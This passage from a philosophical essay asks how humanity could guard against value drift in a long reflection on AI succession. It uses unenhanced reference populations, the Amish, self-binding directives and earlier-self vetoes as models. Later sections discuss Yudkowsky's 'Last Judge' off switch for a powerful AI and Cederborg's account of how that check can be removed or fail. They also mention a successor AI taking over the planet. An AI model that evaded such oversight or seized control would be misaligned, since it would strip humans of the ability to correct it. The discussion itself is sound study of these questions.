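The Covid-19 vaccine trials are a clearer warning, because people left the comparison groups once the treatment was shown to work. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, Moderna's trial enrolled 30,420 volunteers and assigned half of them to a placebo. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020, five months after the trial began, and the company then offered it to everyone in the trial. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12,649 people from the placebo group, about 83 per cent, accepted. Some of the others had already dropped out to get vaccinated elsewhere.

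Only a couple of people at one Kansas site chose to stay in the study without the vaccine, according to GBH's *Long-Term Studies of COVID-19 Vaccines Hurt by Placebo Recipients Getting Immunized* (2021). Carlos Fierro, who ran the study there, called this "a loss from a scientific standpoint" but thought it was the right thing to do.

Moderna had planned to follow its volunteers for two years, but *Durability of Protection Against Symptomatic COVID-19* explains that the placebo comparison covered less than seven months. The vaccine was an estimated 94 per cent effective 120 days after the first dose (likely range 90 to 97 per cent). At 200 days the estimate was 90 per cent, but the likely range had widened to between 42 and 98 per cent. So the trial couldn't show with much confidence how quickly protection faded, which was one of the main things people wanted to know.

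Comparisons with the few people who remain unenhanced can also mislead researchers. By the spring of 2022, Baden and colleagues could compare about 15,000 people who had taken a booster with only 670 who hadn't. Those without boosters seemed to catch Covid a third as often as those with them. Baden and colleagues warn against inferring cause and effect from such comparisons, because the groups were no longer random and some people without boosters may have stopped reporting infections. A small unenhanced population could produce equally strange results about values.

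AstraZeneca's trial had similar trouble. *Long-Term Safety and Immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19)* reports that within two years, 73 per cent of the trial's 32,450 participants had taken a vaccine from outside the study. After learning which injection they had received, 26 per cent of the placebo group left early, compared with 19 per cent of the vaccinated group.

*Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover* recommends a partial remedy for losing the placebo group. Everyone eventually gets the vaccine, but nobody learns who got it first, and researchers compare early recipients with late ones. This works if the benefit follows the same course in both groups, though it is less reliable than keeping the placebo group. Researchers studying an enhancement could similarly make half the volunteers wait ten years. That would give them a decade of good comparison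 but leave no one unenhanced for later centuries. It would also be hard to hide from volunteers whether they had been enhanced yet. Karen Mott, a vaccine trial volunteer in Kansas, correctly guessed from her strong reaction to the second dose that she had received the real vaccine, and someone whose memory had suddenly improved would notice too.

*COVID-19 Trial Protocol/Consent Issues Discussed on National Stage* (2021) quotes a World Health Organization expert group that considered it ethical to keep placebo groups in vaccine trials while vaccines were scarce or still experimental, or before health authorities had recommended them. By the same reasoning, withholding an enhancement from some people would be easiest to justify in its first few years. But value drift might take decades to appear, by which time the enhancement could be cheap and popular.

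### How fast a group shrinks

Even slow losses would empty a reference population long before the end of a 10,000-year reflection. Suppose births exactly balance deaths, but 1 per cent of the members leave each year to become enhanced and nobody replaces them. The share remaining after *t* years is 0.99ᵗ, or about 37 per cent after one century and 0.7 per cent after five centuries. A group of a million would have about 6,600 members left after five centuries and would lose its last member in just under 1,400 years.

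Births change this a great deal. In the table, 1 per cent of members still leave each year, but births exceed deaths by varying amounts. All the rates are illustrative.

| Births minus deaths each year, as a share of the group | Size after 100 years | Size after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% of the original | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 270% | About 145 times the original |

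To hold steady, the group needs births to exceed deaths by 1 per cent a year. With 25 years between generations, that means an average of about 2.6 children per couple, if nearly all of them survive to have children of their own. The group could also replace those who leave with new members. If 2,000 people joined every year and 1 per cent left, the group would eventually settle at 200,000 members, whatever its original size. But recruits would come from a world full of enhanced people, and some might have been enhanced themselves before going back. They might be useful judges, but including them would make the comparison less clear.

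The group's makeup can change even if its size stays stable. Suppose half the members are curious about enhancement and leave at 2 per cent a year, while the other half are content and leave at 0.2 per cent. Ignoring births, 13 per cent of the curious half and 82 per cent of the contented half would remain after a century, so the curious would make up only about a seventh of the group. If curious people are also more open to AI succession, the reference population would become less open to it even if no member changed their mind. Large families would keep the numbers up, but they wouldn't correct this bias if children tended to take after the parents who stayed.

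### What the Amish have managed

The Amish, a Christian group descended from Swiss Anabaptists, are the closest existing example of a population that limits its use of technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 of them in North America, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. Few outsiders join, but with five children and 85 per cent retention, each couple raises just over four Amish adults, so the population doubles about every 20 years.

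So a group can sustain itself by having children, even when its members could leave for something as attractive as modern America. But at that rate, the Amish would pass ten billion in about 290 years. They obviously won't, but a reference population with anything like their birth rate could outvote everyone else early in a long reflection. Family size would then decide the verdict, which is no better than letting copies of uploads decide it.

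The Amish have also changed. According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*, they reject televisions, radios and personal computers, and most groups forbid mains electricity. But they use batteries and some solar power, hire drivers although they won't own cars, and readily buy gas grills and shop tools. They worry that technology will bring in foreign values and pull their communities apart, though they don't think it is evil.

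In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems describes some of their compromises. In one settlement, about 100 construction crews left for work every day and needed a way to call home. Ministers feared that mobile phones would bring pornography and secret affairs. Each crew instead shared a bulky landline phone that ran off a car's cigarette lighter and connected to the mobile network. It couldn't send texts or go online. Elsewhere, a furniture maker's customers had started ordering online, so he used a service that turned emails into faxes.

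Some Amish also break the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems doesn't see this as hypocrisy, because members keep discussing how to use each tool and what it does to the community. That flexibility may be part of why the Amish have lasted. But it would be a serious problem in a comparison group, where secret use of an enhancement drug could spoil the results without anyone noticing.

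The Amish would make a poor reserve, too. They depend on outside customers, factories and hospitals, which a group restarting civilisation would have to supply for itself. They also depend on the state. Elizabethtown College's *Government* explains that they pay most taxes but are exempt from Social Security, the federal pension system, because they regard it as insurance. They refuse military service and even self-defence, and they rarely vote unless a local issue is on the ballot. When they clash with officials over schools, zoning or photo identification, a national committee negotiates for them. They have done fairly well because the American political system protects religious freedom. A reference population would need the same tolerance from enhanced neighbours, perhaps for thousands of years.

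### Children who never agreed to take part

Adults can agree to stay unenhanced for humanity's sake, provided their consent is genuine, but most members of a lasting reference population would be born into it. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a smaller version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16 and had fined three Amish and Mennonite fathers $5 each for refusing to send theirs, aged 14 and 15, after the eighth grade. The fathers said that high school would draw the children away from their faith and endanger their salvation. An expert on the Amish testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their church community in America.

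The Court sided with the fathers, partly because only one or two years of school were at stake and the Amish gave teenagers practical training at home. It also said that a way of life based on purely secular reasons would not qualify, however admirable, which would exclude most reference populations. Chief Justice Warren Burger's example was Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons. Parents who kept their children unenhanced to help humanity check its own values would be in the same position.

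Justice William Douglas dissented in part in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (reproduced by Teaching American History) because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's without asking what all the children wanted. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her parents' objection to more schooling. His point would matter even more in a reference population, because a government that wanted to preserve one would side with the parents, whereas Wisconsin had at least argued for more schooling. The child might then have nobody in court to speak for them.

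The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a similar concern in his 1980 paper "The Child's Right to an Open Future". Some rights, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, mean little to a small child. Feinberg thought adults should hold these rights in trust and avoid closing off options before the child is old enough to choose. Bandman's *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) treats Yoder as a test case for this right, since a 15-year-old lost the power to decide about her own education. Writers on genetic engineering often appeal to the right, but *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* finds no consensus on how choosing a child's genes would threaten it.

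The answer depends partly on when an enhancement works. If a drug or implant is just as effective at 18 as at birth, growing up without it keeps both options open. But whether or not parents edit an embryo, the child can't later choose to have developed the other way. Some enhancements might work only while the brain is developing, so waiting for the child's consent would amount to refusing the enhancement.

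Even if an enhancement works at any age, the outside world may move too far ahead for leaving to be a real choice. An Amish teenager who leaves has missed some years of school, but someone leaving a reference population after 500 years might understand the jobs outside about as well as a medieval farmer would understand office work. To keep the choice real, the group would have to teach its children about enhanced society, let them visit it, and give them money and help if they moved. More of them would then leave, and if half of each generation did, the couples who stayed would need an average of four children to keep the population steady.

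The hardest charge to answer is that the group would be raising limited people for everyone else's benefit. Kaas's 2026 short story *Baseline Drift* describes an extreme case. Scientists can no longer find an unmodified human for comparison, so they propose raising children from old embryos in sealed environments, on pre-industrial diets and without screens. Ethicists balk, and when the plan leaks, the public is mostly confused. Some people think the children would be holy, others think they would be monsters, and the project soon closes.

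A reference population is easier to defend if its families think an unenhanced life is better and researchers simply learn from them. The children are then growing up in their parents' culture, as children generally do. If a government instead pays families to have unenhanced children because the numbers are falling, those children exist partly to serve the research. But relying on families who choose this life for themselves would fill the population with people who already dislike enhancement, making it a worse comparison group. Members should also be able to take treatments for serious disease. Denying them a cure for dementia to keep the comparison clean would be like withholding treatment from the control group in a placebo trial, except that these people never volunteered.

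### kh's galaxy without advanced AI

kh's proposal in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* is mainly a design for a reserve. kh had AI in mind more than human enhancement, and wanted a guarantee for ordinary people in case AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly. Every living person would have the option of moving to a galaxy with a permanent ban on advanced AI. The only exception would be whatever AI enforced the ban, and it would probably have to stay more capable than the inhabitants forever.

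People who moved there would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before advanced AI as possible, with familiar institutions still working. Nothing elsewhere could affect them, and they couldn't see what had happened to everyone else. One way to do this would be to pick a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe hid all outside activity. Outsiders wouldn't intervene even if the inhabitants turned to fascism or were about to kill themselves with engineered diseases. kh estimates that there are roughly ten reachable galaxies for every person alive, so everyone else would lose very little by giving one up.

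kh also considers several changes to the plan:

- A time limit on the ban, besides making it easier to word, would let people involve AI in their lives later, after much more thought. But a refuge that lasted 100 or 1,000 years would disappear long before the verdict of a 10,000-year reflection unless somebody renewed it.
- Each person could branch into two copies, one who moved and one who stayed. This would make an excellent comparison, because both groups would start with exactly the same people. But copying a person probably requires uploading them, which is one of the changes a reference population is supposed to avoid.
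- Ideally, the choice would belong to the version of the person from before AI, so that AI could not have influenced it. For enhancement, the nearest equivalent is to ask people before their first treatment and keep a record of the answer. An upload's operators could also put the question to an old snapshot.

One reader replied that humanity might lose its unity and fracture into "a million or billion different galaxies", according to how much contact with AI each person wanted. The reader wanted to shield people from AI they didn't want, but without separating them so completely. This objection is especially strong during a long reflection, when humanity is supposed to be making a decision together, because people in a sealed galaxy couldn't hear the arguments, vote, or learn the result.

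The proposal also settles part of the question in advance. kh acknowledges that adopting it means rejecting any succession in which humans disappear altogether, though kh would let humanity reconsider after reflecting together. Someone who thinks AI should eventually use every galaxy would object that the refuge rules out that option. An opponent of succession might reply that keeping the refuge is the only outcome that lets a mistake be corrected. Settling another galaxy is also one of the radical steps that Toby Ord wants to postpone until after the reflection. Before then, the refuge would have to be much closer, such as on an island or in a region, and would be far harder to seal off.

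kh doubts that the promise would survive if AI systems did begin improving themselves rapidly, even if people tried to keep it. The reason for asking anyway is to make people think concretely about how much an AI would have to preserve, and for how long.

### Isolated judges and informed ones

Isolation protects the judges from persuasion, but it may leave them unable to understand what they are judging. In a note on reflection, kh gives the example of someone who watches videos of a distant future and calls it meaningless nonsense. kh thinks that to judge that future properly, this person might have to work through its major decisions in the order people made them, hear the arguments and perhaps try some of the experiences. Someone who did all their thinking alone would probably still find that future empty. A sealed population that emerged after 1,000 years to judge enhanced humanity would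 have the same difficulty, and might reject a good verdict because it was unfamiliar.

Contact with enhanced people informs the judges, but it would also change them through trade, entertainment and marriage as well as argument, even if they took no enhancement themselves. In Kaas's story, supposedly untreated people sleep and learn better than expected because cleaner air, better lighting and fortified food have been changing them all their lives.

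In this reconstruction, a reference population could have three sets of communities. The first would live in full contact with enhanced people and study their arguments. The second would receive only written arguments, after a delay and with an equally skilful reply, a restriction similar to the Amish phone that couldn't send texts. The third would hear nothing about the debate until shortly before the vote. If support for succession rose only in the first set, social influence would be a likely explanation. If it also rose in the second, the arguments would deserve more credit. They could still be wrong, and all three sets could share the same human blind spots.

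Each sealed community could be used for only one test, because its members would then have read the arguments. Researchers would need new communities for the next round, and those might take a generation to prepare. Ten rounds at 25-year intervals would take 250 years, and a long reflection could last that long. It is harder to justify keeping thousands of people, especially children, ignorant of the most important debate in the world.

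### Which dangers remain

A reference population helps most with the risk of undue persuasion, because people who haven't heard an argument can be used to test how it spreads. This would only expose undue influence, though, and somebody else would have to act on the finding.

Keeping an unenhanced population wouldn't prevent an enhanced majority. A million unenhanced people in a world of ten billion would cast 0.01 per cent of the votes, so their judgement would have little influence unless the rules gave them a separate vote. It also wouldn't stop irreversible acts. An unenhanced population could help humanity recover from a failed enhancement, but not from a successor AI that took over the planet they all lived on.

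The group is also vulnerable to changes in its safeguards. Enhanced people could abolish its privileges, take its land, or tempt its members away with better offers. The Amish pay taxes but rarely vote, and they have kept their way of life under a government that has never needed their permission for anything. A reference population with a veto over AI succession would be much more inconvenient to its protectors.

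## Giving earlier selves a veto

Adults considering an enhancement could act as unenhanced judges themselves, rather than relying on a separate community, by setting limits beforehand on what their later selves may do. Before her first dose, Ines might forbid any later treatment that weakens her attachment to her family. She might also ask officials not to count her vote on AI succession if she changes sides while taking the drug.

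A limit like this has to hold even when the later Ines sincerely objects. If she could drop it at will, it would restrain her only while she agreed with it. An agreement that binds a person's later self in this way is called a Ulysses contract.

### Tying yourself to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story as a model of rational behaviour in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). People who expect to choose badly later can act now to make a better choice more likely, usually by changing their surroundings, as when a drinker pours the bottles away. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* quotes Elster's description of self-binding in addiction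 as "a technique for quitting" that doesn't depend on willpower alone.

Ulysses had several advantages that Ines would lack. He knew what the song would do to him and that its effect would end once the ship had passed. Afterwards he was glad of the ropes. His crew couldn't hear the song, so it couldn't win them over too.

Elster later doubted that whole societies can bind themselves in this way. He had once treated constitutions as a society's version of Ulysses's ropes, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he pointed out that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their rivals or descendants. A society also has nobody outside it to keep it bound, as Ulysses's crew did for him, so its members can remove the constraints if enough of them want to.

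Both doubts apply to a long reflection. When Ines restricts her own future, the same person at least makes the rule and lives under it. If one generation wrote a veto into law for the next 10,000 years, nearly everyone it restricted would be someone else. Those later people, many of them enhanced, would also have to enforce it.

### A document, a friend or an earlier copy

The earlier self could exercise a veto in three ways.

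| Form of veto | Who decides when the time comes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Whoever interprets them | Nobody can talk a document round | They cover only what the writer foresaw |
| Trusted agent | Someone the earlier self chose | An agent can respond to surprises | The agent may die, change or give in |
| Earlier copy | A snapshot of the earlier self | It has the earlier self's own judgement | It requires uploading and depends on what others tell it |

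Suppose Ines writes that she refuses any treatment that would make her care less about her family. Ten years later, after taking an enhancement drug, she moves abroad for work and rarely phones home. Somebody has to decide whether the drug or ordinary life caused the change, and the document won't help much. Her unenhanced sister could judge better, since she knows what Ines used to be like and can ask her questions. But her sister will die, and might take the drug herself first. If each agent appointed to make such judgments chose a successor, the agents' values could drift over the centuries just as the deliberators' might.

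An upload could leave behind a copy that remembers exactly why it made the rule. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggested leaving an earlier version behind to check the changed one, and also mentioned a voting system, which would let several versions decide together.

The commenter guesses that most successes would come from the enhanced mind keeping a promise, and doesn't expect monitoring to be enough by itself. General kindness might turn into a form of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, and under nearly every version of that view, the atoms in existing people could be put to better use. The post's author replies that a mind that grew out of kindness probably wouldn't kill people, since killing is rarely kind. But an enhanced Ines could favour succession without wanting anyone killed, if she thought happier beings should gradually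 take humanity's place. A promise to particular people would give her a reason to hold back, and her earlier copy could remind her of it.

Keeping the promise might get harder as she changed. The commenter suggests learning from couples who stay in love as they grow, but says that couples can grow together, whereas an enhanced mind would have to keep caring about people who could no longer be its intellectual partners.

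### Ulysses contracts in Dutch psychiatry

During mania or severe depression, people with bipolar disorder often refuse treatment they would want when well. A self-binding directive lets them agree in advance to compulsory treatment. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, it differs from an ordinary advance directive partly in that patients can't revoke it in the circumstances they wrote it for.

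The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Patients must be at least 16 and must write the directive with the professional treating them, and an independent doctor must check that they are competent to do so. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) lists what the directive has to contain: the signs that should trigger treatment, the kind of care, how long it may last, when the directive expires and whom to contact. A second psychiatrist must review the case, and a judge must authorise the treatment. To cancel the directive, the patient has to meet the same conditions as for making it, including the competence check, so someone in a manic episode can't simply cancel it.

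Germany has no special law on self-binding, but it lets people refuse psychiatric treatment in advance and drop the refusal without formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because someone who drops a refusal is accepting care, which carries relatively little risk. The same reasoning could apply to enhancement. Ines should be able to cancel her consent to a new treatment easily, since she would then stay as she is, but cancelling a veto on an irreversible act should be much harder.

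For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven Dutch patients who had such directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most thought the directives gave patients more control over their lives. One patient said she never became dangerous enough for doctors to admit her under the usual rules, so without a directive she had to get worse before she could get help. Some patients avoided compulsory care because their directives reminded them of what they had wanted, which led them to accept treatment voluntarily.

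The practical problems were serious. One hospital ward didn't learn that a patient had a directive until a week after admitting her. A nurse practitioner expected a court to authorise treatment within three days, but it took longer. Another paper with the main title *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares three countries, reports that the Dutch procedure can take over four weeks, although a crisis can develop in days. Van Melle and colleagues want judges to decide within 24 hours. Delay would be a much bigger problem with a fast-running upload, which could live through decades in four weeks.

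Very few Dutch patients have a directive, and those who do probably like the idea more than most. Gergel, Das and colleagues surveyed more people in Britain for *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). In October 2017, a charity emailed their questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The researchers asked whether it was a good idea to respect people's advance plans even if they no longer agreed with them during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who took part, 77 per cent said definitely or probably yes, and 10 per cent said no.

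Gergel and colleagues then analysed written explanations from 565 of these people. Of the 463 supporters, 411 said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not at other times. Among the 65 opponents, 26 thought their decisions when ill could still be valid, and one described being happy and productive during mania. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the plan.

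The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the list completed it or a parallel questionnaire for carers, and the question began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. But many of the people who explained their answers spoke from experience, since 62 per cent had been in hospital for their condition and about a third had been detained there.

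Most of them also seemed to assume that doctors would override them only once they could no longer make treatment decisions. Some theorists would enforce a directive against a competent patient, but Gergel and colleagues call this the most controversial model. A veto over an enhanced person would require that model, because Ines is more competent than when she wrote her instructions.

### When nobody returns to approve

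Binding psychiatric patients to an earlier directive is easier to justify because they usually return to the state of mind in which they made it. They can then say whether the compulsory treatment was right, and change or cancel the directive before the next episode.

People with advanced dementia don't return to their earlier selves. In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who had earlier asked for euthanasia in writing. Her directive was unclear about timing, since it referred both to the point when she would have to enter a nursing home and to a time she would choose herself. In the home she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it wasn't time yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She stirred and tried to get up during the procedure, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

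A court acquitted the doctor of murder in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and ruled that doctors may act on a written request from someone who can no longer express a will because of advanced dementia, provided they meet the law's other conditions. They must interpret the request in light of the circumstances and watch for behaviour that suggests the patient no longer wants it. The judges accepted that no one could tell from this woman's remarks what she now wanted.

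Nobody could ask her afterwards whether the doctor had followed the right version of her, so only other people could judge, and they disagreed. The same would be true if an earlier Ines vetoed a change and the enhanced Ines never went back to her old state. If she did go back, she might well approve of the veto, but Joe Carlsmith's argument about self-approval implies that her approval wouldn't prove much either.

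Brain implants are more like enhancement, because the later person is competent and may have gained abilities. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, consider volunteers who agree before surgery to have the implant removed when the trial ends. A woman known as Patient R had a device that warned her of epileptic seizures. She didn't want it removed, and afterwards she said she had lost a part of herself. In another study, a user of a robotic arm began to say "I moved my arm" instead of saying she had moved the robot's.

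Zhao and Lin don't think such changes invalidate the original consent. The volunteer may have fully understood the surgery and its risks, but she couldn't have known what depending on the device would be like. Her earlier agreement therefore shouldn't settle whether to remove it. They would ask volunteers for consent again at intervals and let them leave a trial without having the implant removed. They also cite an argument by Hurst and Bobier against using Ulysses contracts to overrule competent volunteers who change their minds about removal.

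This argument rests on a few striking cases, and Zhao and Lin don't estimate how common such attachment is. It's still a strong argument against letting an earlier Ines force surgery or drug withdrawal on the later one, but a weaker argument against letting the earlier Ines veto what the later one may do to other people.

### Which self should have authority

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but expects that he may lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In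 middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that her husband couldn't release her from the promise, because she had made it to the young man he once was, who in an important sense was no longer there. Parfit believed that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees, so a person's later self can be a little like a different person from the earlier one. If enhancement weakens the connection enough, the earlier Ines has her own claim on whoever holds her veto.

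But the wife would want to know why he had changed his mind. He might have grown fond of being rich, or he might have studied farming and learned that his plan would leave the peasants in debt to moneylenders. The young man would probably want her to ignore him in the first case and listen in the second, but the promise as he worded it applies to both. A better promise would let her revoke the document if she thought his reasons would have persuaded him when he was young.

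A comment on the blog post *What We Owe the Past* suggests the same test. At 20, Alex vows to give money every month to a charity that installs water pumps. By 30, Alex has learned that the charity does harm. If the older Alex could go back and briefly explain this, the younger one wouldn't make the vow, because Alex's real aim was to help people. Humans can only guess how the younger self would respond, but an upload could run the snapshot and find out.

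Austin, who wrote the post, defends a stronger claim on behalf of past selves. At 17 he committed to attending Catholic mass every Sunday, and at 27 he still usually goes, although his view of the Church has become more complicated. He partly wants his 37-year-old self to take the promises he makes now just as seriously. He thinks the obligation is limited, and that people should honour their earlier values when doing so requires little sacrifice. Several readers replied that their past selves were a source of information but had no authority over them. Either view could support taking the earlier Ines's wishes into account, but neither gives her an absolute veto.

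The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed music, painted the same picture repeatedly and opened her mystery novel at a different page each day. Dworkin imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented, and that she now had pneumonia that doctors could easily cure.

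Dworkin thought the doctors should let Margo die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a peanut butter sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole is going well. He argued that because Margo could no longer form views about her life as a whole, her earlier views were still the ones that counted.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor who had criticised psychiatric Ulysses contracts in the 1980s, replied in 1995. She doubted that most people have such a settled plan for their lives. Healthy people also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and may fear a condition that turns out to be quite pleasant. They can't revise their decision once they find out. Margo is the one who will die, and Dresser thought that Margo's present interest in a life she enjoys should come first.

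Dworkin and Dresser would probably both side with the enhanced Ines over the earlier one. Dworkin gives the earlier Margo authority only because the later one has lost the capacity to reflect on her life, but enhancement has increased Ines's. Dresser gives weight to the person who exists now and knows what her condition is like, which is the enhanced Ines. So the best-known argument for letting an earlier self decide doesn't apply to enhancement.

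The case for a veto must instead rest on the people Ines's decision would affect. The Russian's document also affected the peasants, and his wife didn't have to control his thoughts or his health to keep the land from him. Similarly, the earlier Ines could let her later self think, argue and stay enhanced, but give her earlier vote on succession priority.

### A veto held by the people of 1700

A veto for a whole generation raises a harder problem than a veto for Ines. In 1700, slavery was legal in much of the world, almost no women could vote, and English law treated a wife's property as largely her husband's. If the people of that time had held a permanent veto over later changes in values, they might well have blocked abolition and women's suffrage. Many would have done so sincerely, and some would have thought they were protecting humanity from corruption.

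Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Abolitionists might be glad slavery had ended, but he expects most of them to recoil from interracial marriage, and perhaps to wonder if abolition had been a mistake. He thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify people today, precisely because things will have improved. Horror is therefore poor evidence that the future has gone wrong.

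He nevertheless considers giving someone a final check before a powerful AI acts on its prediction of what humanity would want. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the planned outcome and "return one bit of information, 1 or 0". The judge could approve or reject the plan but not edit it, because someone who could edit it could impose a plan of their own.

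Yudkowsky doesn't commit to having a Last Judge, and says it would be difficult to set one up safely. His general rule is to trust nothing until you've seen that it works better than you do. In his example of how hard the job could be, the judge sees weeping parents who have lost their infants to some new arrangement, reads wise philosophical arguments in its favour, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. He says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get them all right.

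He is more willing to let later selves stop earlier ones. In his scheme, humanity's distant future selves could fairly easily warn people off something they would regret, but would need much stronger agreement to make people do a particular thing that nobody yet understood. The reason, which also applies to earlier selves, is that preventing a narrow range of outcomes takes less power and carries less risk than choosing a single outcome for everyone.

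Limiting the veto to irreversible acts would remove much of the danger. Abolition could be undone, as France showed when it ended slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, so people in 1700 with a veto only over permanent changes would have had no grounds to block abolition. They could still have blocked the eradication of smallpox, which was meant to be permanent and which some of them might have seen as interference with God's judgement.

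A veto could also delay a decision instead of blocking it. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but can't stop a determined House of Commons. If earlier selves could postpone succession for a century, the delay would take up 1 per cent of a 10,000-year reflection and give critics time to find a flaw. Delaying abolition by a century would have been monstrous, because enslaved people would have kept suffering. Delaying succession would do much less harm if humanity was already safe, unless AI systems were suffering under human control.

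The number of people needed for a veto also matters. Suppose 100 earlier selves examine a good proposal, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. If any one of them can block it, the chance that it fails is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but if blocking takes a majority, the chance is practically zero. If each has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a bad proposal, a majority would still block it about 97 per cent of the time. Requiring a majority works better on these illustrative figures, but they assume that the earlier selves make mistakes independently, whereas a hundred people from 1700 would share many of their prejudices and a hundred copies of Ines would share nearly everything.

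### How an earlier judge can fail

Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that nobody should rely on such a judge for safety. In the variant he considers, the off switch goes to an extrapolated person, the mind that some procedure predicts a real person would become with more knowledge and thought.

The switch might not work, because people could remove it. Reckless people might do so if they were sure their plan was right, and careful people might do so under pressure. If the judge kept rejecting their plans, they might conclude it was faulty, and if they feared a rival was about to launch something terrible, they might go ahead without its approval. A long reflection is supposed to protect humanity from such races, but a faction of enhanced people who were tired of waiting could reason in the same way.

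Cederborg's main objection is that the judge can work as designed and still let a bad plan through. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so the procedure extrapolates something different from the person they chose, whom he calls Steve. The resulting mind sees that the plan is bad, but it also realizes that it didn't come from a human and feels it has no right to overrule humans, so it doesn't object. The real Steve wouldn't object either, since he shares the misunderstanding behind the plan.

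Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it could make matters worse. If the plan and the judge both depend on the same mistaken assumption, a judge who noticed the mistake would disapprove of the procedure and fail the test, so the requirement would select judges who couldn't see the mistake. Cederborg accepts that a judge might still be useful, as a seatbelt is, but people who overestimate the protection it gives may take more risks, like a driver who thinks a seatbelt prevents all injuries.

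An ordinary snapshot of Ines avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to guess what she would become, but she wakes up knowing nothing about the past 500 years and has to trust whoever briefs her. Enhanced people could leave out evidence, or run many copies with different briefings until one approved, and then show the public only that one. To prevent this, unenhanced people would need to control the archive and publish every run.

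An earlier self who doesn't get a long enough briefing will be out of date. For instance, her instructions might forbid machines from voting but not cover a person whose brain is half machine. She might also reject a sensible plan because she had never heard of the problem it was meant to solve.

But a thorough briefing changes her. If she needs ten years to understand the proposal, she will make new friends, hear the arguments that persuaded her later self, and perhaps be persuaded too. If officials save this version and brief it again for the next decision, then after 50 such decisions the "earlier" Ines will have lived through 500 years of new experience. Officials could prevent this by starting from the original snapshot each time, though each briefing would have to be longer than the last. People could also keep snapshots from several dates. If versions from years 0, 200 and 400 all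 objected to a plan, their objections would be harder to dismiss as out of date than the oldest version's alone.

### Whether a veto can protect itself from repeal

The simplest way around a veto is to abolish it. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber examined whether a rule can be used to change itself. Suppose a constitution says that a two-thirds majority can change any of its rules, and two-thirds vote to require three-quarters from then on. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but also contradicts it. Countries do amend their amendment rules, and courts and citizens treat the results as law, although some legal theorists, notably Alf Ross, thought the contradiction made it logically impossible for a rule to amend itself.

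Suber concluded that a rule is law because people accept it, rather than because it follows logically from earlier rules. If he is right, no wording can make a veto permanent. One clause could forbid repealing the veto, and another could forbid repealing that clause, but both would lose force once enough people, judges and officials stopped accepting them.

A rule's wording can still slow down people who want to change it. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The clause doesn't expressly protect itself, so lawyers have debated whether Congress and the states could repeal it first and then take the equal votes away. In Suber's game Nomic, whose players take turns changing the rules, some rules start out immutable. Players must vote unanimously to make one of these mutable before they can amend it on a later turn. A veto on succession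 could work similarly, with a century between the vote to weaken it and any vote for a succession it would have blocked.

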